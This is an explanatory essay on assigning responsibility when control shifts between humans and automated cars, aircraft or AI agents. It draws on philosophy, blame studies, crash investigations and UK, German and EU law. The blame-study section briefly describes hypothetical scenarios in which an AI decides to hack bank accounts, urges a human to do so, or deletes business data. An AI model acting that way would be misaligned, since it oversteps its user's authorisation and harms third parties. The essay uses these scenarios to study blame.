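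People normally hold someone responsible for a harm only if she had some control over what happened, could have known what might result, and had a fair chance to act differently. Philosophers call the first two the control condition and the epistemic condition, and Kiener (2025) notes that many scholars fear nobody will meet either when an AI system causes harm. The user in the example mainly lacked knowledge. When control passes from one party to another in an emergency, a person may meet each condition at some moment but never all of them at once.

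### A crash that begins under one driver and ends under another

Suppose a car is driving itself at 108 km/h (30 m/s) towards a broken-down lorry, with no room to swerve. The car can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 56 metres to stop.

| Time | Distance to the lorry | What happens | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 s | 190 m | The software mistakes the lorry for a road sign | Car |
| 0 s | 100 m | The car issues a takeover request | Car |
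| 1.0 s | 70 m | The driver grabs the wheel and the software switches off | Driver |
| About 1.5 s | 56 m | Braking can no longer prevent the crash after this point | Driver |
| 2.0 s | 40 m | She sees the lorry | Driver |
| 2.7 s | 19 m | She brakes | Driver |
| 3.4 s | 0 m | The car hits the lorry at about 88 km/h | Driver |

She takes over in 2.7 seconds, which is the average Zhang and colleagues found. For half a second, she has control and could still prevent the crash, but she does not know about the lorry. By the time she sees it, she can only reduce the damage. The car had control while stopping was easy, but a car cannot feel guilt or pay compensation.

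The driver's responsibility depends largely on what she was doing earlier and what the manufacturer had told her. If it had told her to watch the road, she may be at fault for looking away, even though she could do little in the last two seconds. If it had told her she could watch a film, she did nothing wrong at any point. A record of who had control at the moment of impact would be the same in both cases.

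Blending the two parties' commands can cause harm even when control is never transferred. Suppose a robot is heading for a post. The operator steers to pass one metre to the left of it, and the software one metre to the right. If the robot averages the two commands, it hits the post. Either command alone would have been safe, so an investigator would not find that either party had made a mistake. The fault lies in the rule for combining the commands, which somebody chose months earlier.

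### Matthias's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when nobody seems fairly answerable for a harm, because nobody both controlled what happened and could foresee it. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines create such gaps. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator answers for what a machine does. Matthias argued that neither can predict what a learning machine will do, so holding them responsible would be unfair. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

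According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the less people can control a technology or intervene in it, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible. On that reading, an operator's responsibility would rise and fall during a mission as she and the robot exchanged control.

One weakness in Matthias's argument is that it makes responsibility depend on very precise foresight. The car's manufacturer could have predicted that the software would misread something, even if it could not have predicted the mistake with this lorry. Similarly, dog owners cannot say when a dog will bite, yet few people think this excuses an owner who lets an aggressive dog run loose.

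In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He points out that holding someone responsible can mean tracing an act to their character or judgement, asking them to explain it, or making them bear the consequences. Even if no individual deserves blame for a crash, people can still demand that the manufacturer explain it, compensate the victims and correct the software.

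Having the company explain an accident works well for repairing the damage and preventing the next crash. It works less well for a victim's family who want to know who wronged them, because a thorough explanation may show that nobody did anything blameworthy. Changing roles also make the explanation harder to get, because the company may know what its software did and the driver may know what she saw, but neither may know how one affected the other.

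Kiener thinks the problem is that too many people are responsible rather than too few. In the example, these could include the driver, the engineers who trained the software to recognise lorries, and the manager who decided that a hand on the wheel was enough to complete a transfer. This seems closer to most real accidents than the idea that nobody is responsible. But if several people are partly responsible, each can blame the others, and victims may have just as much trouble getting an answer.

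Some philosophers are less troubled by responsibility gaps. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes writers who doubt that gaps exist from those who accept them but see little reason for concern and those who consider them serious. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that gaps are sometimes welcome, and that allowing them is an advantage of autonomous machines. A person facing an agonising choice might reasonably prefer to leave it to a machine. But when roles can change at any time, she could also hand over control just before a decision goes wrong to avoid the blame.

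### When the nearest human takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator rather than on no one, even if she had little control over what the system did. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

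One of her main cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode in which they no longer overrode commands that would stall the aircraft.

One pilot pulled back on his control stick, and the nose rose. The angle of attack should have been about 3 degrees, and the wing would stall at about 10. The angle reached 23 degrees and later 41, so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the computer accepted the reading again and the warning restarted. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through his own stick, so one could push forward while the other pulled back without either realising. The aircraft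 hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators attributed the crash to several factors, including the frozen sensors, how the aircraft presented information, the pilots' training and their response. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

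Elish partly attributes this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it disconnects as designed and the crew cannot cope, no certified component has failed, so only the pilot is left to blame. American rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, however much of it the software controls. A transfer of control therefore moves responsibility to the pilot when she is least prepared for it.

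In *The limits of almost totally safe systems*, Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) draw a related lesson from the same crash: advances in technology can tempt people to build systems their operators cannot understand.

The pilots were still partly responsible. Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover, and lowering the nose would have ended the stall. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice at flying manually when they had to do it for four minutes. Blaming them alone leaves out the people who decided how pilots would train and what the aircraft would show them.

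Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made the machine report that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so the technician gave another. The technicians could have learned of the error only from patients who said they felt pain. The press blamed the computer, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer.

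Elish uses this contrast to suggest that operators are most at risk of unfair blame immediately after a well-publicised accident. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, for example, the press soon turned its attention to the safety driver. Blame also seems to depend on whether operators could see that something was wrong. A takeover request shows them that something is wrong, which is necessary for safety but also makes it easier to say afterwards that they were warned.

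Elish chose a handful of famous accidents, so her argument shows how blame can shift to an operator, not how often it does.

### Meaningful human control

If responsibility gaps and scapegoats are both possible, it is sensible to design systems so that someone can fairly answer for what the systems do. The best-known proposal is meaningful human control. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and others promoted the idea for autonomous weapons (Douer and Meyer, 2018, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*). Commanders would have enough information to make a conscious decision and be able to intervene.

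The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise in 2018 by setting two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for those actions.

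Tracking does not require anyone to be at the controls, so it is well suited to changing roles. Auto GCAS meets the condition when it pulls an F-16 away from the ground, because the pilot would want this even if she is unconscious at the time. The Birmingham robot failed the condition while its operator was awake, by driving her away from a hazard sign she wanted to read.

Tracking becomes less clear when people want different things. A rescue commander may want the robot to reach the next room quickly while the operator wants to look at the sign. If the robot returned to the route, it would respond to the commander's reasons but go against the operator's. A robot that is supposed to follow whoever is in charge has to know who that is at every moment, but in a conflict for control the two sides disagree about who is in charge.

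The tracing condition can also be met when roles change rapidly, but because it requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, the person who receives control may understand almost nothing about the system. On Lion Air 610, neither pilot had heard of MCAS, so an investigator could not trace its actions to anyone in the cockpit who understood it and would have to trace them to the people who designed and approved it. The condition does not specify how to divide responsibility when several people qualify.

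With software agents, tracing responsibility depends on records that may not exist. Mirsky and colleagues point out that connecting agents and tools does not settle who is responsible for each subtask, or what should happen when one of them cannot do its part. They recommend that the software coordinating the agents track responsibilities and unfinished commitments as well as progress. Such a record would help show whether a user had agreed to a substitute file or the agent had used one without asking.

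### Matching responsibility to ability

Flemisch and colleagues proposed a principle that applies more directly to each transfer: a person's ability, authority, control and responsibility should be in balance. Nobody should be held responsible for a task they lack the permission or ability to carry out. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) take this to mean that a driver's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the car at that moment. That ability includes having enough time as well as skill.

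In the crash with the lorry, the driver gets authority and control after one second, but she can do almost nothing to prevent the crash. By this standard, she bears little responsibility for the final seconds. The principle also implies that designers should not let a car complete a transfer until the driver is ready. The readiness tests that several governments proposed for the UN rules are meant to ensure this.

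Responsibility is hard to assign when roles change because authority, control, ability and responsibility itself change at very different speeds. Authority can pass to a driver at the press of a button and control within a second, but she may need more than half a minute to steer steadily again. Her responsibility may depend on terms of use that she accepted when she bought the car. If an operator and a robot override each other every few seconds, the operator may never have control long enough to understand the situation.

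The principle would also excuse neglect if it were applied only to the final moment. A driver who falls asleep has almost no ability to take over, but this should not reduce her responsibility if she had promised to stay awake. Investigators therefore need to ask how she lost that ability and whether the system's design made the loss likely. Douer and Meyer describe the opposite problem, a "double bind" in which an operator has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out. Even if the principle excuses the operator, it does not identify who should be held responsible instead.

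### Measuring the human's share

Douer and Meyer propose a number for how much a human contributes to a system's outcomes. They begin with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Shao and colleagues also used to score how evenly users and agents shared the initiative. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The human's responsibility is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who already knows the machine's part:

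responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, such as whether a weapon fires, and Y is what the machine contributes, such as its advice. The score is 0 when the machine's advice completely determines the outcome and 1 when knowing the advice does not help predict the outcome.

Suppose the machine recommends "yes" half the time, and the operator is equally likely to depart from a "yes" or a "no". Without knowing the advice, an observer faces one full bit of uncertainty. If the operator departs from the advice 3% of the time, the uncertainty that remains is

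−0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.19

Her score is therefore 0.19. If she departs from it 30% of the time, her score rises to 0.88. She makes the final decision in both cases, but in the first she rarely changes the outcome.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to a rational operator with her own information. When the machine was more than twice as good as she was at telling the two apart, her responsibility score fell below 20%. When it was three times as good, her score was close to zero. When they were equally good, she scored 40–60% if both were skilled and 60–80% if both were not, because poor advice is less worth following. Her score also rose when her values differed greatly from the designers' values. For instance, if she was much more worried than they were about hitting civilians,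 she would rely less on the machine even if it was more accurate.

In this model, the operator's score was the same whether the weapon needed her approval to fire or would fire unless she stopped it, because her information and her decisions were the same in both arrangements. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop can be an empty gesture, and may expose that person to blame for outcomes they hardly influenced.

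That warning is valuable, but a high score does not mean the human used good judgement. An operator who ignored the advice and decided by coin toss would score 1. An operator who followed the advice 97% of the time would score 0.19, and so would one who did the opposite 97% of the time. Someone who checks every recommendation thoroughly and nearly always agrees gets the same low score as someone who approves them all without looking, although only the first would catch a serious mistake.

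Permission prompts produce another odd result. An agent that asks to run a command is always recommending "yes", so its recommendation does not help predict the user's answer. If Y is only the recommendation, a user who approves 97% of requests, as Claude Code's users did, scores 1. Y would have to include the command itself to give a more sensible score.

Changing roles cause a further problem because the measure assumes that the system behaves the same way throughout. Suppose an operator follows the machine's advice in half of her decisions and chooses independently of it in the other half. Her scores for the two halves are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. An analyst who pooled all the decisions would find that she departed from the advice 25% of the time and give her a score of 0.81. Neither 0.5 nor 0.81 would show which arrangement applied when something went wrong.

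Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model ignores time and averages over many events, since they designed it to help compare systems in advance. They contrast it with an earlier measure for single events, which gives each party a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that party's action to decide the outcome. If a car and its driver both failed to brake, and either could have prevented the crash alone, N is zero for both and each scores 1. This measure is closer to what an investigator wants to know, but it shows only that each could have changed the outcome, not whether it is fair to blame them.

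### Whom people blame

The public and the press assign blame without a formula. To study this, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had people read about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver steered, and the backup driver was supposed to correct mistakes. Each driver could be a human or a machine.

When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, people mostly blamed the backup driver, human or machine. When the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup driver did nothing, both were at fault. In that case, people blamed the human more. The size of the difference varied a great deal across five studies:

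| Study | People in the analysis | Extra blame for the human, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with two drivers | 786 | 16.9 |
| Comparison with one-driver cars | 382 | 17.5 |
| Choice between hitting one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Realistic news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| Realistic news articles, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last result is the best guide to American opinion, and it shows a small gap of 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about one to four. Awad and colleagues count it as a replication. The direction does match, but a gap this small is much weaker evidence than a gap of 17 points that the public is lenient toward machines.

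The first study also showed that the blame a machine receives depends on its partner. A machine that was the main driver got 57 points when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although both cars behaved identically. The human backup seems to have taken some of the blame off the machine, as we would expect from Elish's argument.

Beckers and colleagues tested whether people blame a driver less when she can hardly respond. Their 250 participants read about a driver who crashed after failing to take over when her car suddenly prompted her to. She had been watching the road, using the entertainment system or daydreaming. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware and less able to take over, but still blamed her far more than the car or its manufacturer. How able they thought she was had no detectable effect on how much they blamed her. The results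 suggest that a 50-point drop in perceived ability would reduce her blame by no more than about 12 points.

People excused the human much more in another setting. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 adults judged a court case in which an AI had helped a human reviewer reach a bad decision. On a seven-point scale, they rated the reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 when the AI only organised documents, 4.44 when it made a recommendation that the reviewer could change, and 3.87 when the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors. Their rating of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76 across the three versions. The versions differed in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the reviewer's loss of authority.

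The two results may be compatible. The reviewer had a limited role from the start, whereas the driver was supposed to supervise the car and lost the ability to do so while on duty. People may more readily excuse someone who had little power than someone who had power and failed to use it. A takeover request instantly gives power to a person who had little, and observers may judge her as if she had held it all along.

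With software agents, it also matters who chose the harmful step. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI and a human who together caused a theft from bank accounts. They varied who gave the instruction and who decided to hack the accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100:

| What happened | Human's blame | AI's blame |
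|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The human asked for money, and the AI decided to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the human to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money, and the human decided to hack | 94 | 26 |

When either the human or the AI chose the method alone, that side got most of the blame. When one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, people blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or followed it. Perhaps they thought the human was freer to refuse than the AI was. This suggests that a user's approval could matter a great deal when an agent proposes a plan. If she accepts a plan that openly includes the harmful step, she comes closer to the position of someone who ordered it.

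In a further study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. The user's ratings fell, but the AI's hardly changed. Blame therefore depends partly on who appears in the story, which matters when early news reports describe the driver but not the engineers.

Other studies have produced mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite 2025 work in which people held AI more responsible than humans in everyday collaboration, and another 2025 study that found little difference in healthcare. *The Double Standard of Ownership* reports experiments in which people never blamed an artificial agent more than its owner, but it also notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. That pattern need not contradict Awad and colleagues, because comparing blame for two separate crashes is different from dividing the blame for one.

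Since an AI cannot pay, someone eventually has to divide the blame among people and companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as one in which an AI deleted important business data. Each juror divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. After being told that an AI cannot legally be at fault, the jurors divided the fault again without it.

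Three jurors first divided responsibility the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After the AI was removed from the list, one juror moved its whole share to the company. Another raised the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, which lowered the company's share even though the AI was its product.

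How often blame "leaked" away from the company depends on the standard. If the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, some of that fault went to others in 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI. If everyone's share should rise in proportion, the figure was 27%. The victim received more blame than the first standard allows in 40 of 97 judgements, and more than the second allows in 13 of 95. Some jurors may have changed their minds between the two rounds, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

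## How courts and laws divide responsibility

A court cannot assign part of the fault to an AI, although some of those jurors did, so the law has to divide it among people and companies. In two prominent American cases, the person behind the wheel remained the driver even while software was steering. A British law due to take full effect in 2027 moves responsibility for the driving to a company while its software has control. European Union rules place duties on the companies that make and use a system, regardless of who has control at the time.

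### The Tempe crash and the driver who was only watching

The pedestrian whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe on 18 March 2018 was Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver was Rafaela Vasquez. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives these times:

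| Time | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s before impact | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down to where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 s before | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Is still looking down |
| 1.2 s before | Recognises an imminent collision and holds back from braking for one second, with no alarm | Is still looking down |
| About 1 s before | Is still holding back | Looks up |
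| 0.2 s before | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 s before | Switches off | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 s after | Is off | Brakes |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software controlled the car but was designed not to brake, while Vasquez was supposed to act but had received no signal. After that, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision completely. The car only began to slow down because it was too late to do that.

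The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. One reason for switching off Volvo's system was that the brakes had no rule for which commands took priority if both systems sent them. Uber avoided that problem by making Vasquez the only emergency backup.

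Vasquez had control for only the last 0.02 seconds before impact, in which the car travelled about 35 centimetres. Other records were much more informative about her part in the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet for Uber's software, but its log showed no input from her at the time. Her phone account had streamed a television show throughout the trip, and the camera showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

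The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch both the road and the software. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez, the backup driver, originally faced a charge of negligent homicide, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023)).

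Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone partly fits this outcome, since only the person in the driver's seat was convicted. But Vasquez had a clear duty to watch the road, and doing so would probably have given her time to react. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her inattention against Uber's decisions.

### Benavides v. Tesla and the division of fault

A jury in a civil case can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's Autopilot software on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to supervise it. Claims Journal (2026) reports that McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring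 Dillon Angulo.

In *Benavides*, Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* reports that blaming the driver had worked in an earlier trial, in which the driver himself was suing and had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first of these trials in which the victim was someone outside the car. The judge sent the case to a jury because reasonable jurors could find Autopilot's design defective.

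In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Expert Institute, a company that finds expert witnesses for lawyers, explains how this affected the damages:

| | Amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
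| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

The jury's division of fault reduced the compensation Tesla owes but not the punitive damages, because those are meant to punish Tesla for its own conduct. Tesla therefore owes nearly three-quarters of the total, although the jury found it one-third responsible. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement offer (Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

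Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, filed with other business groups, asks that court to reverse the judgment. The verdict does not bind other juries, but it shows that a manufacturer can be partly at fault even when the driver plainly neglected his duty.

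Vasquez and McGee were legally responsible even though neither received a timely request to take over, because both had a duty to supervise the software throughout the journey. This rule is easy to apply, since a transfer of control does not change the driver's legal role. But it depends on people watching reliable automation for long periods, which they do badly. *Benavides* partly corrects for this by letting a jury consider whether the manufacturer's design encouraged the driver to look away.

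### How Britain plans to move responsibility with control

This difficulty was one reason the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which are official law reform bodies, recommended a different approach. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), their joint report, argues that people whose attention has wandered from the road should not be accountable for failing to notice problems. The commissions wanted a clear legal line between software that assists a driver and software that replaces one.

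The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* draws this line through official authorisation. To qualify, a car must be able to drive safely and legally in specified places and conditions without anyone watching the road in order to intervene. If the authorised software still needs someone ready to take over, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" when she switches it on. Her legal position then changes during the journey:

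| Stage | Her position |
|---|---|
| The software is driving | She is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives |
| The car has issued a takeover request | She remains immune until she takes control or the time limit expires |
| She takes control | She is a driver again, with some protection from the consequences of what the car did earlier |
| The time limit expires without a response | She loses her immunity even though she has not taken control |

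The immunity covers offences such as speeding, careless driving and running a red light. She still has to be fit to drive, insure the car, pay tolls and make sure children wear seat belts. She loses the immunity if she deliberately tampers with the car to make the software drive where it is not authorised to.

The government must set requirements for the takeover request. Anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive it. The user must have enough time to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. When the time runs out, the car must alert the user again and deal safely with any failure to respond.

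Failing to respond to a request to take over is not in itself an offence. The user has done nothing illegal if the car parks safely at the roadside, but she could be liable for stopping unnecessarily if it stops in a motorway lane. However, she keeps her immunity if an offence results from the car's failure to handle the missed request as its authorisation requires. Medical emergencies are harder, because someone who has had a stroke cannot answer a request. The Law Commissions considered the existing law on this unsatisfactory.

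The protection after a handover covers drivers who receive control too late. In the commissions' example, a car turns the wrong way into a one-way street, and the user takes over but cannot avoid a collision. She commits no offence if the car's earlier driving caused the problem and she drove as well as could be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

The driver in the earlier lorry example would therefore probably commit no offence. The car had already put her in danger, and she took over in an average time. The company would have more to explain, because the car issued its request only 3.4 seconds before the crash.

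The Act creates a slightly odd incentive. A user who immediately responds to a request becomes a driver and has only the narrower protection, while one who ignores it keeps full immunity until the time limit. The more cooperative user therefore takes on legal risk sooner, though few people would work this out in an emergency.

### What the company owes

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer. This company is generally responsible for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the government can order the company to correct the problem, compensate road users or pay a penalty. The Act requires officials to assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's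 state of mind, so they do not have to decide whether the software was careless or meant to break the law.

The company does not commit a driving offence when its software drives badly, but it can commit a crime by giving the government false information relevant to safety or withholding information it has to provide. The maximum prison sentence is normally five years, but rises to 14 years if the false or missing information hid a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Senior managers who agreed to the original offence can also be guilty of it.

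This arrangement suits regulators who want companies to report problems and fix them. But if a car kills someone while driving itself and the company has been honest, there may be nobody to prosecute for the driving. The victim's family may find that hard to accept, even if it is fairer than convicting a passenger who was allowed to look away.

Families would not have to wait for a prosecution to receive compensation. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer pays when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and victims do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that this may also cover the person in the driver's seat.

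Much of the scheme is not yet in operation. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, and the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, left it to other rules to cover how control returns to the user. The length of the takeover period is undecided, and the Department for Transport has asked for views on a fixed minimum, citing the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157 as an international benchmark.

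### What German drivers still have to notice

Since 2017, German law has allowed drivers to turn their attention away from the road while approved software drives, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals them to. They must also take over if "obvious circumstances" show that the software can no longer be used as intended.

The Law Commissions rejected this second duty for Britain. They pointed out that even attentive drivers often cannot cope with a burst tyre, and that someone who is hard of hearing or playing loud music may not notice a siren. If an ambulance approached and the car issued no takeover request, a German driver might be at fault for failing to respond, while a British user-in-charge would not be.

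The German rule could help when the software does not detect its own failure, as in Tempe. But a danger can look much more obvious after a crash than it did to a driver who was allowed to look away. The British rule gives the driver a clearer signal to act on, but it makes safety depend more on the car detecting when to send one.

### EU duties on the makers and users of AI

The EU's AI Act covers many systems other than cars, including software agents that screen job applications. Suppose an agent rejects some applications itself and passes others to a recruiter. Because the Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, Article 14 requires the developer to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. The recruiter must be able to understand the agent's limits, notice malfunctions, reject or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The design must also help her stay aware that she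 may tend to rely on it too much.

The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement resembles the principle that ability, authority, control and responsibility should match. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws.

Article 14 is much less specific than the British Act about the moment of transfer. It sets no minimum time for the recruiter to understand a case that the agent has passed to her, and it does not make her responsible for everything that happens afterwards. Like permission prompts, it lets her reject a bad decision but does not ensure that she notices it. Anthropic's professional testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands when they could have rejected them.

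These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

A breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the Act does not itself entitle victims to compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive lets them claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, which include software and AI. A person who suffers injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

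Under these rules, a takeover request that comes too late could count as a defect, so the manufacturer could be liable even if the driver has control when the crash happens. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects it introduces later through a software update.

The directive would change the result for victims in a case like *Benavides*, because a manufacturer's liability to an injured person does not fall when someone else also contributed to the harm. If a European court found Tesla's design defective and awarded the same compensation, the victims could seek the whole $129 million from Tesla, not just 33% of it. Tesla could then try to recover part of the money from McGee. But if the careless driver was the one injured, the court could reduce her compensation.

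The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the client who lost money because an agent used an outdated file. She would have to rely on her contract or on national negligence law.

### When a software agent acts for its user

Most rules that apply to such cases were not written specifically for today's agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows programs to make contracts even if no person reviews the terms. If a user tells an agent to buy printer paper and it orders from a shop's automated system, the lack of final human approval does not invalidate the purchase.

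The model law also lets a person cancel some transactions if she made a mistake while dealing with a program that gave her no chance to correct the mistake. This protects someone who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's website. The rule fits less well if her own agent misunderstood a request for 10 packs and ordered 100, because the agent made the mistake. A permission prompt showing the quantity would give her a chance to stop the order, but it could also make it harder for her to argue later that she had not agreed.

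Companies have had little success blaming their own software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. The chatbot was acting for the company, so the decision gives only limited guidance about agents that act for customers.

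Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not divide fault between the developer and the user, who can still argue about whose conduct caused the damage and whether either could have foreseen it.

### Proving who had control

These rules are useful only if someone can establish what happened. In Britain, a user who claims immunity must prove that the software was driving and that the time limit after any takeover request had not expired. If she claims the car failed to deal safely with a missed request, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

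She will usually depend on the company for this evidence. The Law Commissions recommended that cars record when their software is switched on and off and where collisions occur, and that companies share the relevant data with users and insurers. The Act allows the government to require companies to collect and share data, but the detailed rules are still to come.

German law requires cars to record the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the software, as well as takeover requests and technical faults. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, and companies that use these systems must generally store the logs for at least six months.

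A duty to record data is of little use if the company does not hand the data over. In August 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the Benavides crash, and that an expert working for the victims then recovered the data from the car. The revised Product Liability Directive gives companies a reason to cooperate. If the victim has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer can still try to prove that it was not defective.

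The Tempe case also shows why a record of changes in control is not enough to divide responsibility. To establish Vasquez's part in the crash and Uber's, investigators needed to know what the software had detected, when it sounded the alarm, why it did not brake and where she was looking. Even a perfectly accurate log of changes in control would not have included these facts, and one that rounded times to the nearest second could not have shown whether she took over before or after the impact.

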